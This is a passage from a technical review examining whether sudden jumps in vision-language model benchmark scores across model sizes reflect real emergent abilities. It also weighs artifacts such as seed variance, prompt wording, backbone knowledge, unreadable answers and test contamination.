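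T also varies between projects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of a language model and found that the spread between runs was about twice the sampling error expected from 1,000 questions. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), also a language-model study, found a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three training runs. Repeated evaluations of fixed models varied by 0.2 to 1.2 points on maths tests of 30 and 83 problems.

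Retraining a large model just to measure T is usually too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests using the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. This captures small fluctuations late in training, but it can't show whether another run would have learned a skill that this one missed, because the last few checkpoints would all lack that skill.

### Running the same model again

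With greedy decoding, a model should give the same answers every time. In practice, computers can add numbers in a different order between runs, and the rounding differences occasionally change a token. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran Qwen3-VL 8B three times with greedy decoding on five tasks, and the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on each. It warns against using these figures as error bars, since all three runs used the same questions.

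Prompt wording makes a larger difference. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models with 61 prompts. Repeating the same prompt gave a standard deviation below 0.3 points for the open models, while changing it moved some scores by up to 15%. The table compares the scores of the three InternVL2.5 models under the simplest prompt with their average over all the prompts, after removing the best and worst 10%. MMStar is a test of 1,500 questions chosen because they need the image, and MVBench is about videos.

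| Test | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 38B | Gain, 1B to 8B | Gain, 8B to 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Simplest | 50.0 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| MMStar | Average | 43.6 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 18.0 | 5.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | Simplest | 36.6 | 49.5 | 59.3 | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | Average | 33.1 | 47.8 | 57.9 | 14.7 | 10.1 |
| MVBench | Simplest | 60.6 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| MVBench | Average | 58.4 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 9.8 | 3.1 |

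On all three tests, the smallest model loses the most when the prompt changes, so the gap between the 1B and 8B models widens while the gap between the 8B and 38B models hardly changes. On MMStar with the simplest prompt, scores rise by 14 points per tenfold increase in size between 1B and 8B, and by 9 between 8B and 38B, going by the sizes in the models' names. Averaged over prompts, the gains are 20 and 8 points. The curve of score against size therefore bends gently or sharply depending on the prompt, even though the weights and questions are the same.

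The average isn't a neutral standard, though, because some of the 61 prompts are deliberately awkward, including one with an instruction to act as a careless student. The 1B model may also lose points because it follows instructions badly rather than because it has weaker vision. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked by hand that their program read the answers correctly and found over 99% agreement, but they report this only for InternVL2.5-38B and GPT-4o. LLaVA-OneVision 7B's average was within one point of its score on the simplest prompt on every test, but the study didn't include the 0.5B model, which matters more for the EgoSchema jump.

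Even punctuation can affect how models rank. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested 48 formats by combining four sets of option labels, four ways of separating a label from its text and three ways of separating the options. The models' ranks varied across the formats, although the meaning of the questions stayed the same.

The evidence on whether option order affects accuracy is mixed. *Order Matters* (2024) put the correct answer in each of the four positions on MMBench questions and found that accuracy was highest when it came last. On a Vietnamese benchmark, *VMMU* (2025), shuffling the options changed accuracy by only 0.33% and did not change the ranking of models. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested eight open models that process sound as well as images. On its misleading questions, three random shuffles of the options changed the accuracy of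 five models by at most two points, but Qwen3-Omni lost 11.2 points and Video-SALMONN-2 gained 5.4.

An effect of that size could create or hide a jump if it applied to only one of two neighbouring models. Saxena and colleagues checked for this in six BLINK comparisons where a smaller model had beaten a larger one from its own family. The smaller model kept its lead in all 11 reorderings they tried. The size of its lead changed about as much as it did when they ran the models on different hardware.

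Studies that require the right answer in every order of the answer options report larger effects. In *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (2024), this rule lowered accuracy by 16.9% to 30.4% of its original value. Much of a drop like this may come from removing lucky guesses, as seemed to happen with LLaVA-v1.5 on MMBench.

A useful way to check a jump between two models is to run both with the same set of reasonable prompts and option orders, chosen in advance, and measure how much the gap between their scores varies. The variation in each model's own score is less informative, because a prompt that is hard for both models lowers both scores and may not change the gap.

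### One seed jumps and another climbs

The most thorough study of retraining, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), used transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. It trained them on two tasks. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer backwards, with hints that mark the position of each digit. The training examples had lengths of up to 30 for counting and 35 for addition, while the tests used lengths of 60 and 40, so a model could pass only if it had learned a method that works on longer examples than it had seen.

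At each model size, Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models on counting and 200 on addition, changing only the random seed. They varied size by adding either layers (depth) or attention heads in each layer (width). An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the model uses when it processes the current one.

Scaling curves are usually drawn with one model per size. Drawn this way for the counting task, the curve for seed 93 stays low and then jumps, while the curve for seed 205 rises almost in a straight line. Whether a researcher reported emergence or smooth growth would therefore depend on which set of models they had trained. Giving every size the same seed number doesn't make the models comparable, because a network with more weights gets entirely different starting values. Each curve is one random draw per size, which is also what a developer releases as a model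 family.

The results at many sizes are bimodal, meaning they fall into two clusters. Some runs learn the general method and others don't, with few in between. A curve looks smooth when successive models come from the same cluster and jumps when one comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

On the addition task, four statistics describe how these distributions change with size:

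- The most common result, or mode, jumps from low to high within a narrow range of sizes.
- The mean over all runs rises more gradually.
- The share of runs that score above 20% also rises gradually.
- So does the mean score of those successful runs.

The main exception to the gradual pattern is the step from two layers to three. With fewer than three layers, no run succeeds at the longer additions. With three, a cluster of highly successful runs appears. The same happens when the number of heads per layer goes from one to two. Zhao and colleagues interpret these steps as marking the minimum capacity for the task. So their results include a true threshold, but it is at a smaller size than the one where most runs begin to succeed. A family with one model per size would probably show its jump at the wrong size.

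The clusters don't come from the strict scoring, because they remain under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

On a third task, larger models applied a rule more consistently than smaller ones, but which rule they learned varied between seeds. The models had to turn English statements into questions after seeing examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct, moves the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" With 80 seeds at each size, the three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

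### How often would luck look like a threshold?

Suppose a training run of a small model has a 30% chance of learning a skill, and a run of the next size up has a 70% chance. If a developer trains one model of each size, there are four possible outcomes:

| Small model | Large model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| Fails | Fails | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |
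| Succeeds | Fails | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

Nearly half of such families would appear to show the skill emerging at the larger size, although both sizes can learn it and neither does so reliably. If failed runs score 10% and successful ones 90%, each of these families shows a jump of 80 points, while the average over many runs rises by only 32 points, from 34% to 66%.

Testing more sizes doesn't remove the problem. If four sizes had success chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, about 54% of model families would show a single clean switch from failure to success. The switch would fall between the two middle sizes in 23% of all families, and at the lower or upper step in about 15% each. In another 39% of families, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

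Repeating the training runs helps, but it takes many runs to compare two model sizes reliably. If one size succeeded in three of ten runs and another in seven of ten, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.18 in Fisher's exact test). Detecting a difference between 30% and 70% with 80% power takes more than 20 runs per size. Showing that a small model can't learn a skill is also hard. If all five runs fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 45%, and after ten failures it could be 26%. A single success is much more informative because it proves that a model of that size can learn the skill.

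### Two clusters in a real language model

Zhao and colleagues also wanted to test models that people use, but training even a small commercial model from scratch 80 times would cost too much. Instead, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, and then trained the whole model further. They did this 80 times for each training mixture, which combined news text with a different share of questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark.

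With 5% MMLU data, most of the 80 models scored close to 0% on the test. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The loss on MMLU also showed the split at 10%. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. But the loss on the training data had one smooth peak, so the split was not simply due to some runs training better overall than others.

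The clusters seem to differ mostly in whether the models answer in a valid format. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't giving valid answers. Models that score well above 25% have also recovered some knowledge. A change in answer format could also cause a jump in a curve with only one model per size, and may explain LLaVA-OneVision's jump on nuScenes before the final training stage.

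The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't split at 10%. Its runs all scored around 25% or higher, which fits with larger models learning the skill more reliably. But the 1.5B models went through their data five times and the 0.5B models only twice, so size isn't the only difference. The number of runs is also unclear, because the main text gives 80 and the appendix 20. If there were 20 runs and none failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

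Replacing two layers only approximates full retraining, and it could understate or overstate how much runs differ. All 80 models kept the same weights from the original training in their other layers. Full retraining would vary those too, and might produce larger differences. However, the experiment damages a skill the model already had and gives it little data to recover. Zhao and colleagues chose these conditions because they expected clusters near the limit of what a model could relearn. Ordinary training uses far more data, so nearly every run might succeed. The experiment shows that runs of a real language model can split into two clusters, but not how often this would happen with released models.

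### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies full retraining and looks for the cause of the jumps. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) had trained nine extra runs at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, for ten runs per size including the original.

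Baherwani and colleagues gave these models four simple tasks, including repeating a string of characters and continuing a numbered list. For each skill, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token was the correct one. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string. All ten models at 160M and all ten at 410M did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

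In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the model had suddenly learned where to look in the text. They tested this by patching, which means copying part of one model's internal activity into another:

1. They gave the prompt to the first checkpoint that had the skill and recorded the attention pattern of every head, meaning how much weight it put on each earlier token.
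2. They gave the same prompt to the checkpoint just before it and replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one.
3. They repeated this for each head and noted how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They then replaced the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together.

With 16 attention patterns replaced, the earlier checkpoint assigned the correct token about as much probability as the later one. Replacing the pattern of any single head was not enough. In the string task, for example, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the place in the text to copy from. The earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task once it had the right attention patterns.

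Patching identifies a change inside the model that is sufficient to produce the skill, whereas a score curve shows only when the skill appears. The result also partly meets the demand by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell for evidence of a new mechanism, and it suggests why the timing is random. Until a head happens to develop a useful pattern, there is little signal about which way to adjust the model's weights, so training can go on for a long time without visible progress.

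Baherwani and colleagues tested that explanation on artificial tasks with known correct attention patterns. In one, each cell in a row depends on a small group of neighbouring cells in the row before. The rule stays simple as the rows get longer, but with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When they nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, progress began after about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Adding heads also helped, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the pattern. A small model may therefore fail a task because it didn't find the pattern before training ended, even though it is large enough to represent the solution.

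This could matter for VLMs, which often have to find a small detail among hundreds or thousands of visual tokens. But the study includes no images, so that is a guess. All its Pythia models have under half a billion parameters, and the tasks are elementary. The researchers also measured each skill on one prompt at a time. The same model learned different examples of a task at different moments, so a score averaged over many questions would rise less abruptly. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt used in the test, which favours a strong result on that prompt. But across prompts for the string task, the most effective heads in the 410M models overlapped nearly five times as much as random selection would predict.

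The same Pythia runs varied much less on broad benchmarks. van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on tests such as ARC Easy and SciQ, two sets of science questions, was largely consistent between seeds. The exceptions were two of the 50 runs, both at 410M, which had sudden spikes in their training loss. Yet the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with similar averages can therefore have learned different things. Most claims of emergence are about one narrow skill, where chance differences between training runs are most likely to matter.

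### How much do VLMs vary between trainings?

Direct measurements of variation between runs are scarce, and most come from training a finished VLM a little further. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, added a layer to LLaVA-1.5 7B and trained it three times. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B three times to check whether descriptions match images. *TTRSD* (2026) used five seeds to adapt Qwen3-VL-4B to maths and logic tests. The table gives standard deviations between runs, in percentage points.

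| Study | Runs | Smallest | Largest | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wu | 3 | 0.1 (POPE) | 0.7 (MMBench in Chinese) | BLINK 0.5, SEED 0.5 |
| *Perturb, Repair, Verify* | 3 | 0.1 (POPE) | 0.6 (ViVerBench) | MMMU 0.5, MathVista 0.5 |
| *TTRSD* | 5 | 0.2 (MathVerse) | 1.3 (WeMath) | MathVista 0.8, MathVision 0.4 |

*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) comes closest to repeating a VLM's ordinary training. It instruction-tuned a LLaVA-type model several times, and most of the standard deviations were within about 1%.

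If the scores of two model sizes each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across repeats, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and 95% of repeats would fall within 1.4 points of the average gap. If each standard deviation is 1.3 points, 95% would fall within 3.6 points. LLaVA-OneVision's 1.9-point gain on EgoSchema from 7B to 72B could come from the larger variation, but its 33-point gain from 0.5B to 7B could not.

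These figures are probably too low, because Liu and Wu trained only 3% of the model's parameters, their three runs shared the same data order, and none of the studies retrained the backbone. Older work on smaller models suggests that earlier training stages matter too. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) fine-tuned five models that combined vision with BERT, an early language model, ten times each. The average standard deviation was 0.3 points, and a model's best and worst runs were often a point or more apart. Changing the seed for the previous stage, in which the models learned from images and captions, could also move scores by more than a point. In *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022), ten runs on an image search task differed by up to 2.44 points.

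A standard deviation also describes results poorly when they fall into two clusters, and three runs may miss one of the clusters. If a model fails to learn a skill in a fifth of training runs, three runs will all succeed about half the time.

At least one study of vision models did find clusters. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained CLIP image encoders to judge whether two shapes are the same, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of image. In each of the two best set-ups, most of the five runs did well on all three tests, but one run in one set-up and two in the other did much worse. The starting weights were identical, so the difference must have come from how the training images were grouped into batches. These models classify images and don't answer in text, but their results are the closest visual parallel to those of Zhao and colleagues.

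Training on very few examples can also be unstable. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted VLMs to detect new kinds of object from a handful of images. On one dataset, three seeds scored 6.8, 11.6 and 15.0. Across eight datasets, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score.

Other visual skills appear reliably. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find a point in a crowded plot from a description such as "the lowest point" and read off its position. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps, and runs with three other random seeds reached 73% to 76%. When they trained the model on blank grey images instead, almost none of this gain appeared in any of the four runs. A gain of more than 30 points with a spread of 3 is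 unlikely to be luck, at least for this skill at this model size.

None of these studies retrained a VLM family at several sizes, which a direct test of a jump would require. We are therefore inferring from language models that a jump between two VLMs could come from one lucky or unlucky run. This inference is reasonable because most of a VLM is a language model and learns in the same way. But a VLM starts with a trained backbone, so it may already have many of the attention patterns that Pythia had to learn. We don't know whether this makes the visual skills it still has to learn more reliable.

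The LLaVA-OneVision scores don't show whether a jump would reappear either, because the SI and OV checkpoints of each size come from a single run and aren't independent repeats. The SciVerse jump would be a good case to test, because the final stage helped the 7B model far more than the 0.5B model. Someone could repeat that stage for the 0.5B model, starting from the same SI checkpoint and changing the order of the 1.6 million samples. This would take far less compute than retraining the family. If even one run came close to the 7B model's 79.1%, it would show that a 0.5B model is large enough for the task.

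## Is it the number of parameters that made the difference?

A larger VLM has a language backbone with more knowledge and better text reasoning, which can raise its scores on many visual benchmarks even when it ignores the picture. The larger model may also have been trained differently, write its answers in a more readable format, or have memorized more of the test. LLaVA-OneVision's design rules out some of these explanations, but not the most important one, the stronger backbone.

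### What else changes between 0.5B, 7B and 72B?

With LLaVA-OneVision, Li and colleagues came fairly close to varying only the size of the backbone:

| | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | SigLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP |
| Most visual tokens per image | 7,290 | 7,290 | 7,290 |
| Samples after the projector stage | 8.8 million | 8.8 million | 8.8 million |
| Learning rate of the backbone | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
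| Projector parameters | 1.8 million | 20 million | 72 million |
| Batch size after the projector stage | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| Weight updates after that stage | about 17,200 | about 34,400 | about 34,400 |

The projector has to grow because a larger backbone takes a longer list of numbers for each token, but the difference in batch size was a choice. A model's weights are updated once per batch, so the 0.5B model received half as many updates as the other two from the same data, at the same learning rate.

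The difference in batch size matters for SciVerse, the multi-image science test on which the 7B model gained 49 points in the final stage and the 0.5B model gained 2. The 0.5B model received about 3,100 updates in that stage and the 7B model about 6,250. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues tried five batch sizes from 128 to 2,048 on backbones of 1B to 8B, and found that the best size increased with the ability of the backbone and the amount of data. LLaVA-OneVision instead gives its weakest backbone the largest batch. The larger batch can't have crippled the 0.5B model, which gained 39 points on multi-image MathVerse in the same stage, but any repeat of that stage should also test a batch of 256.

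The least certain factor is the text used to train the backbones before any images were introduced. Li and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen-2 models, and their paper doesn't report how much text each of the three was trained on or show that the text was the same. If the amounts differ, the comparison mixes the effect of model size with the effect of the amount of training text.

### Total and active parameters

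Some models, like the largest Qwen3-VL, use only part of their parameters for any one token. They are called mixture-of-experts models, and a label such as 30B-A3B gives both numbers: 30 billion in total and about 3 billion active. LLaVA-OneVision's backbones use all their parameters every time, but many newer families mix the two designs. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, tested four InternVL3.5 models on 7,262 questions that they had filtered from 18 older benchmarks:

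| InternVL3.5 model | Active parameters | Average over seven skills | Visual logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| 8B | 8B | 33.8 | 13.9 |
| 30B-A3B | 3B | 35.9 | 14.1 |
| 38B | 38B | 39.8 | 20.3 |

When the models are ordered by total parameters, visual logic scores hardly improve up to 30B, then rise by 6.2 points between 30B and 38B, a rate of 60 points per tenfold increase in size. When they are ordered by active parameters, the 30B-A3B is the smallest model, yet it beats the 4B and 8B on both measures. Without it, scores rise between 8B and 38B at less than 10 points per tenfold increase, and the sudden jump disappears. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs understand text shown in an image as well as typed text, puts 30B-A3B models in a separate size group. This seems wise for studies of emergence too.

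### When better language skills look like better vision

A question might show a diagram of the heart and ask which chamber pumps blood to the body. A model that has learned some biology can answer without the diagram. A 7B backbone is more likely to have learned the answer than a 0.5B one, so the score on this "visual" question rises with size even though neither model has used the diagram.

The MMStar paper made this problem widely known in 2024 by showing that models could answer many questions in popular benchmarks without the images, either because the wording gave the answer away or because the backbone had already learned it. The MMStar benchmark therefore consists of questions that most models failed without the image.

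The problem has grown as language models have improved. Yuan and colleagues gave five recent models 23,250 questions from the 18 benchmarks without the images, and sampled eight answers to each question from each model. Average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about science diagrams. With the images, LLaVA-OneVision 7B scores 48.8% on MMMU and the 0.5B model scores 57.1% on AI2D. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of the questions because they were too easy without the image. They then removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model gets right, which left only 15.7% of the MMMU questions.

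LLaVA-OneVision's 17-point rise on MMMU from 0.5B to 7B could therefore come mostly from greater knowledge. Knowledge could explain little of such a rise on other benchmarks. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), the 4B and 8B versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 score 5.6% and 7.0% without images, so a 20-point gap between two such models would need another explanation.

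Training can also raise scores on visual benchmarks without improving a model's vision. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave a 7B model an extra round of training on questions about images, without the images, before ordinary training with images. The extra round raised the average on knowledge benchmarks from 28.4 to 30.3 and lowered the average on reading text and charts from 21.5 to 20.8. A second 7B model showed the same pattern. Han and colleagues think the model learned the format of the task and learned to rely on its existing knowledge.

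### Three controls

The cheapest control is to run the same test without images. The prompt and scoring rules should stay the same, as they do in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark. MMStar's developers proposed two measures for the results, which Goyal (2026), in *The Expense of Seeing*, sets out as follows:

multimodal gain = score with images − score without images

multimodal leakage = max(0, VLM's score without images − original backbone's score)

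If a small model scores 45% with images and 35% without, and a large model scores 65% with images and 54% without, the score with images rises by 20 points, but the gain from adding images rises only from 10 points to 11. The large model would show 19 of those 20 points of improvement even without images.

The subtraction can also mislead in the other direction. Let t be the share of questions that a model can answer from the text, and v its chance of getting any of the others right by looking. Its score is then

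score = t + (1 − t)v

With v fixed at 0.4, raising t from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the multimodal gain from 28 points to 20. The larger model seems to benefit less from the images, even though its visual ability is the same. It is safer to compare the two models on questions that neither can answer without the image.

Refusals can also make a model appear to rely on vision more than it does, because a model that refuses to answer without an image scores zero when images are removed. When Han and colleagues asked a range of models what was visible in an image that they had not attached, most named one of the options, but a few replied that there was no image. The prompt should therefore ask for a best guess.

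A second control replaces the image with a written description, such as the table of numbers behind a chart. Goyal calls the difference in score between the two versions the "toll of seeing". In his made-up example, a model scores 95% with a table of share prices and 60% with a chart of the same prices, so it can do the financial reasoning but can't read the chart well enough. The description has to contain everything needed to answer the question, which is feasible for charts, molecules and documents but not for the mood of a photograph. Whoever writes the description can also do part of the model's work by choosing what to mention.

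Goyal prefers this control to removing the image, because removing the image also removes information, so a model's failure without it doesn't show that the model is poor at vision. He predicts, but hasn't tested, that the gap between scores with descriptions and scores with images will grow with model size, because backbones improve faster than the projector's ability to pass on the encoder's output. If he is right, a jump between two sizes should be larger with descriptions than with images.

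The third control is to test the original backbone on the text alone. Training on images changes the backbone's weights in LLaVA-OneVision, so the VLM without images is not the same model as the original Qwen-2. If the VLM does better, it may have picked up answers during multimodal training. Goyal points out that the leakage formula replaces negative values with zero, which hides cases where this training has damaged the backbone's language skills.

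Together, the controls narrow down where a jump between two sizes comes from:

| Where the jump appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
| In the original backbones, on text alone | Knowledge or clues in the wording |
| In the VLMs without images, but not in the original backbones | Multimodal training data, perhaps including test questions |
| With descriptions, but not without images | Reasoning about what the image shows |
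| Only with the images themselves | Getting information out of the image |

### Five backbones trained on the same text

Released families can't separate the effect of a backbone's size from the effect of its reading, because developers fix both before anyone else sees the model. Han and colleagues trained their own backbones with 340 million, 1 billion, 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each size eight different amounts of the same web text, from none to 100 billion tokens, and turned all 40 models into VLMs with one encoder, one set of images and one order of training examples. They then averaged the scores on 16 benchmarks in four groups:

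- General questions about images and questions that need knowledge improved steadily with both size and text.
- Reading text and charts depended much more on size than on the amount of text.
- On tests of counting, depth and spatial relations, the largest models gained most from extra text, while the smaller ones soon stopped improving.

The pattern in the last group means that the gap between two model sizes depends on how much text their backbones were trained on. A jump on such a test could appear in one model family and be missing from another with the same sizes whose backbones were trained on less text.

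Han and colleagues describe no threshold in any group, but they didn't test for one. They report averages over several benchmarks, which could hide a jump on one of them, and they used a single random seed, so chance could also have created or hidden a jump.

They also varied the kind of training text while keeping the model at 3 billion parameters and the text at 30 billion tokens. More code, mathematics and science helped until these made up about 75% of the text, whereas descriptions of the visible world helped only in small amounts. Across 30 mixtures of the two, the average visual score ranged from 30.7 to 32.7. Two 7B models, each trained on a trillion tokens of a different mixture, scored 1.3 points apart. Such differences in the backbones' training text could explain a small bump in a curve, but hardly a jump of 30 points.

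Reasoning text improved results on reasoning tests by nearly the same amount with three different vision encoders. On perception tests, its effect followed no common pattern across encoders. Perception also suffered most when Han and colleagues removed perception questions from the training data, and reasoning suffered less when they removed reasoning questions. That comparison is uneven, because the perception set had 1.8 million questions and the reasoning set had 0.6 million. Still, these results suggest looking first at the backbone's text training for a jump in reasoning, and at the encoder and the instruction data for a jump in perception. Reading is a partial exception, because it depends on the instruction data and also showed the widest gaps between model sizes.

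### Predicting a VLM from its backbone's text scores

If visual scores largely follow language ability, it should be possible to predict them without knowing the number of parameters. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with 34 backbones from seven families, which they turned into more than 150 VLMs using LLaVA-OneVision's architecture and one training recipe. They condensed the backbones' results on more than 200 text benchmarks into a single ability score, S. With D for the amount of multimodal training data in billions of tokens, the law is

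average visual score = A·S + (B₀ − Bₘ·S)·ln D + P₀

A measures how much text ability carries over to images, and P₀ is a constant. The middle term is the benefit of multimodal data. Because Bₘ is positive, stronger backbones gain less from the same increase in data.

For backbones without instruction tuning, A is 0.212, B₀ is 0.0160 and Bₘ is 0.0078. S ranges from −0.369 to 0.339 for models of up to 8B parameters. At 12.5 billion tokens of multimodal data, the law predicts that the strongest of these backbones will score about 14 points higher than the weakest. Quadrupling the data adds only about 2 points for a backbone in the middle of the range.

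Text ability (S) predicted training loss better than the number of parameters did. For the Falcon3 and Llama-3.2 families, the average error was 0.0087 with S and 0.0383 with the number of parameters, even though the version with parameters was fitted separately to each family. The law based on S also ranks Qwen3-1.7B above Falcon3-3B, which is nearly twice as large.

The law can't rule out thresholds, because it is a straight line in S by construction and predicts an average over 35 benchmarks. A sudden 35-point rise on one benchmark would move that average by one point, less than the law's typical error of 1.3. All the models also use the same vision encoder, so the law doesn't cover families in which the encoder changes with size.

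A simple check is to plot the visual score against the backbone's text score instead of its parameter count. If the jump becomes a gradual rise, the two sizes were further apart in language ability than we would expect from their parameter counts. For LLaVA-OneVision, this requires only the text scores of the three Qwen-2 backbones.

### Do larger models look somewhere else?

A larger model might do better because it finds the right part of the image. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, tested this on all three LLaVA-OneVision models. They first blurred the image completely and noted which words in the model's answer became much less likely. They then searched for the regions that did most to make those words unlikely when hidden and likely again when restored.

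Two scores measure how well the resulting map shows what the model used. A good map has a low deletion score, which means the answer gets worse quickly as the most important pixels are removed, and a high insertion score, which means the answer recovers quickly as they are restored.

| LLaVA-OneVision | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.313 | 0.792 |
| 7B | 0.305 | 0.778 |
| 72B | 0.304 | 0.754 |

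The differences are small, and in the example images the three models focus on much the same regions. Across all the models in the study, the size of the language model had no significant effect (p = 0.121), while the design of the vision part did (p = 0.0008).

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Two models can have the same deletion and insertion scores while looking at different places, because the scores don't measure how far their maps overlap. A p-value of 0.121 doesn't show that size has no effect. The test of size also included three Cambrian models whose backbones come from different families, so more than size varied. Xing and colleagues kept only the questions for which every model clearly needed the image (between 34% and 47% of each of three benchmarks). This excludes cases where a large model uses the image and a small one doesn't.

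If the focus regions really are similar, a jump between these sizes probably comes from interpreting the image better rather than from finding the relevant part better. It would still be a real effect of size. Xing and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and found that models often focused on a sensible region but still got questions about reasoning or spatial relations wrong. The study used still images, so it can't explain the jump on EgoSchema, which uses video.

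### Answers that the program can't read

A small model may know the answer but fail to give it as an option letter. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 VLMs on more than 8,000 scanned civil service exam questions and counted an answer as wrong if the scoring program couldn't read it. LLaVA-1.5 scored 12.4% at 7B and 19.0% at 13B, both below the 23.7% expected from random guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute scores this low to unreadable answers or to a basic failure to understand the question.

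If both models were only guessing, the 7B model would have given a readable answer to about 52% of the questions and the 13B model to about 80%, and that difference alone would produce the 6.6-point rise. Qwen2-VL, by contrast, scores 25.5% at 2B, 31.4% at 7B and 44.7% at 72B on the same exams. Per tenfold increase in size, it gains 11 points between 2B and 7B and 13 points between 7B and 72B.

The check is to report two numbers for each size:

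score = share of answers that are readable × accuracy on the readable ones

If a small model gives readable answers to half the questions and gets 60% of those right, it scores 30%. A larger model that gives readable answers to 95% of the questions and gets 62% of those right scores 59%. Nearly all of that jump comes from the larger model giving more readable answers. Since a model may give readable answers mainly to easy questions, the result is worth confirming by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, which doesn't require the model to write anything.

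A program that accepts more forms of answer also helps. Han and colleagues' version looks first for a letter, then for a response that exactly matches an option's text, and finally for an option's text anywhere in the response. The last step can introduce errors, because it would count "there is no car in this picture" as the answer "car".

Scoring faults can also hide progress. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that none of 12 models answered correctly, and 27.8% of these were faulty. Some had a wrong answer in the key, and others had a scoring rule that rejected correct answers given in a different form. Such questions lower the best models' scores most, since weaker models would have failed them anyway.

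### Remembered test questions

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in the training data. All the models in a family may have seen the same copies, but larger ones tend to remember more. In the experiment with invented biographies, language models' memorisation of the biographies changed abruptly with model size. A jump in memorisation could therefore look like a jump in visual skill.

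In their overview table, Li and colleagues mark six tests whose training questions were included in LLaVA-OneVision's training data. This is normal and is not the same as training on the test, but it does expose the models to similar questions. From 0.5B to 7B, the median gain is 21 points on the six marked tests and 14 on the other 24 that use percentages. From 7B to 72B, the median gains are 4 and 5 points, respectively. Gains shrink more on the marked tests, perhaps because the 7B model learned more from the training questions than the 0.5B model did. But most of the marked tests are about diagrams and documents, and the 7B model already scores 80% or more on five of the six, which leaves less room for the 72B model to improve.

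One check for contamination, used in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, is to remove the question but keep the image and answer options. A model that still picks the right option much more often than chance is either recognising the item or exploiting a pattern in the options. If the larger model does this and the smaller one doesn't, the jump in scores may not reflect a real gain in capability.

The other check is to use questions newer than the training data. The LLaVA-OneVision results include something close to this, MM-LiveBench, which draws on current web pages. Li and colleagues used the edition from June 2024, the month they finished collecting their data. The three models score 49.9%, 77.1% and 81.5% on it. The gain is again large up to 7B and small after that, and the models are unlikely to have memorised this material.

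## Why do some scores fall as models grow, and sometimes rise again?

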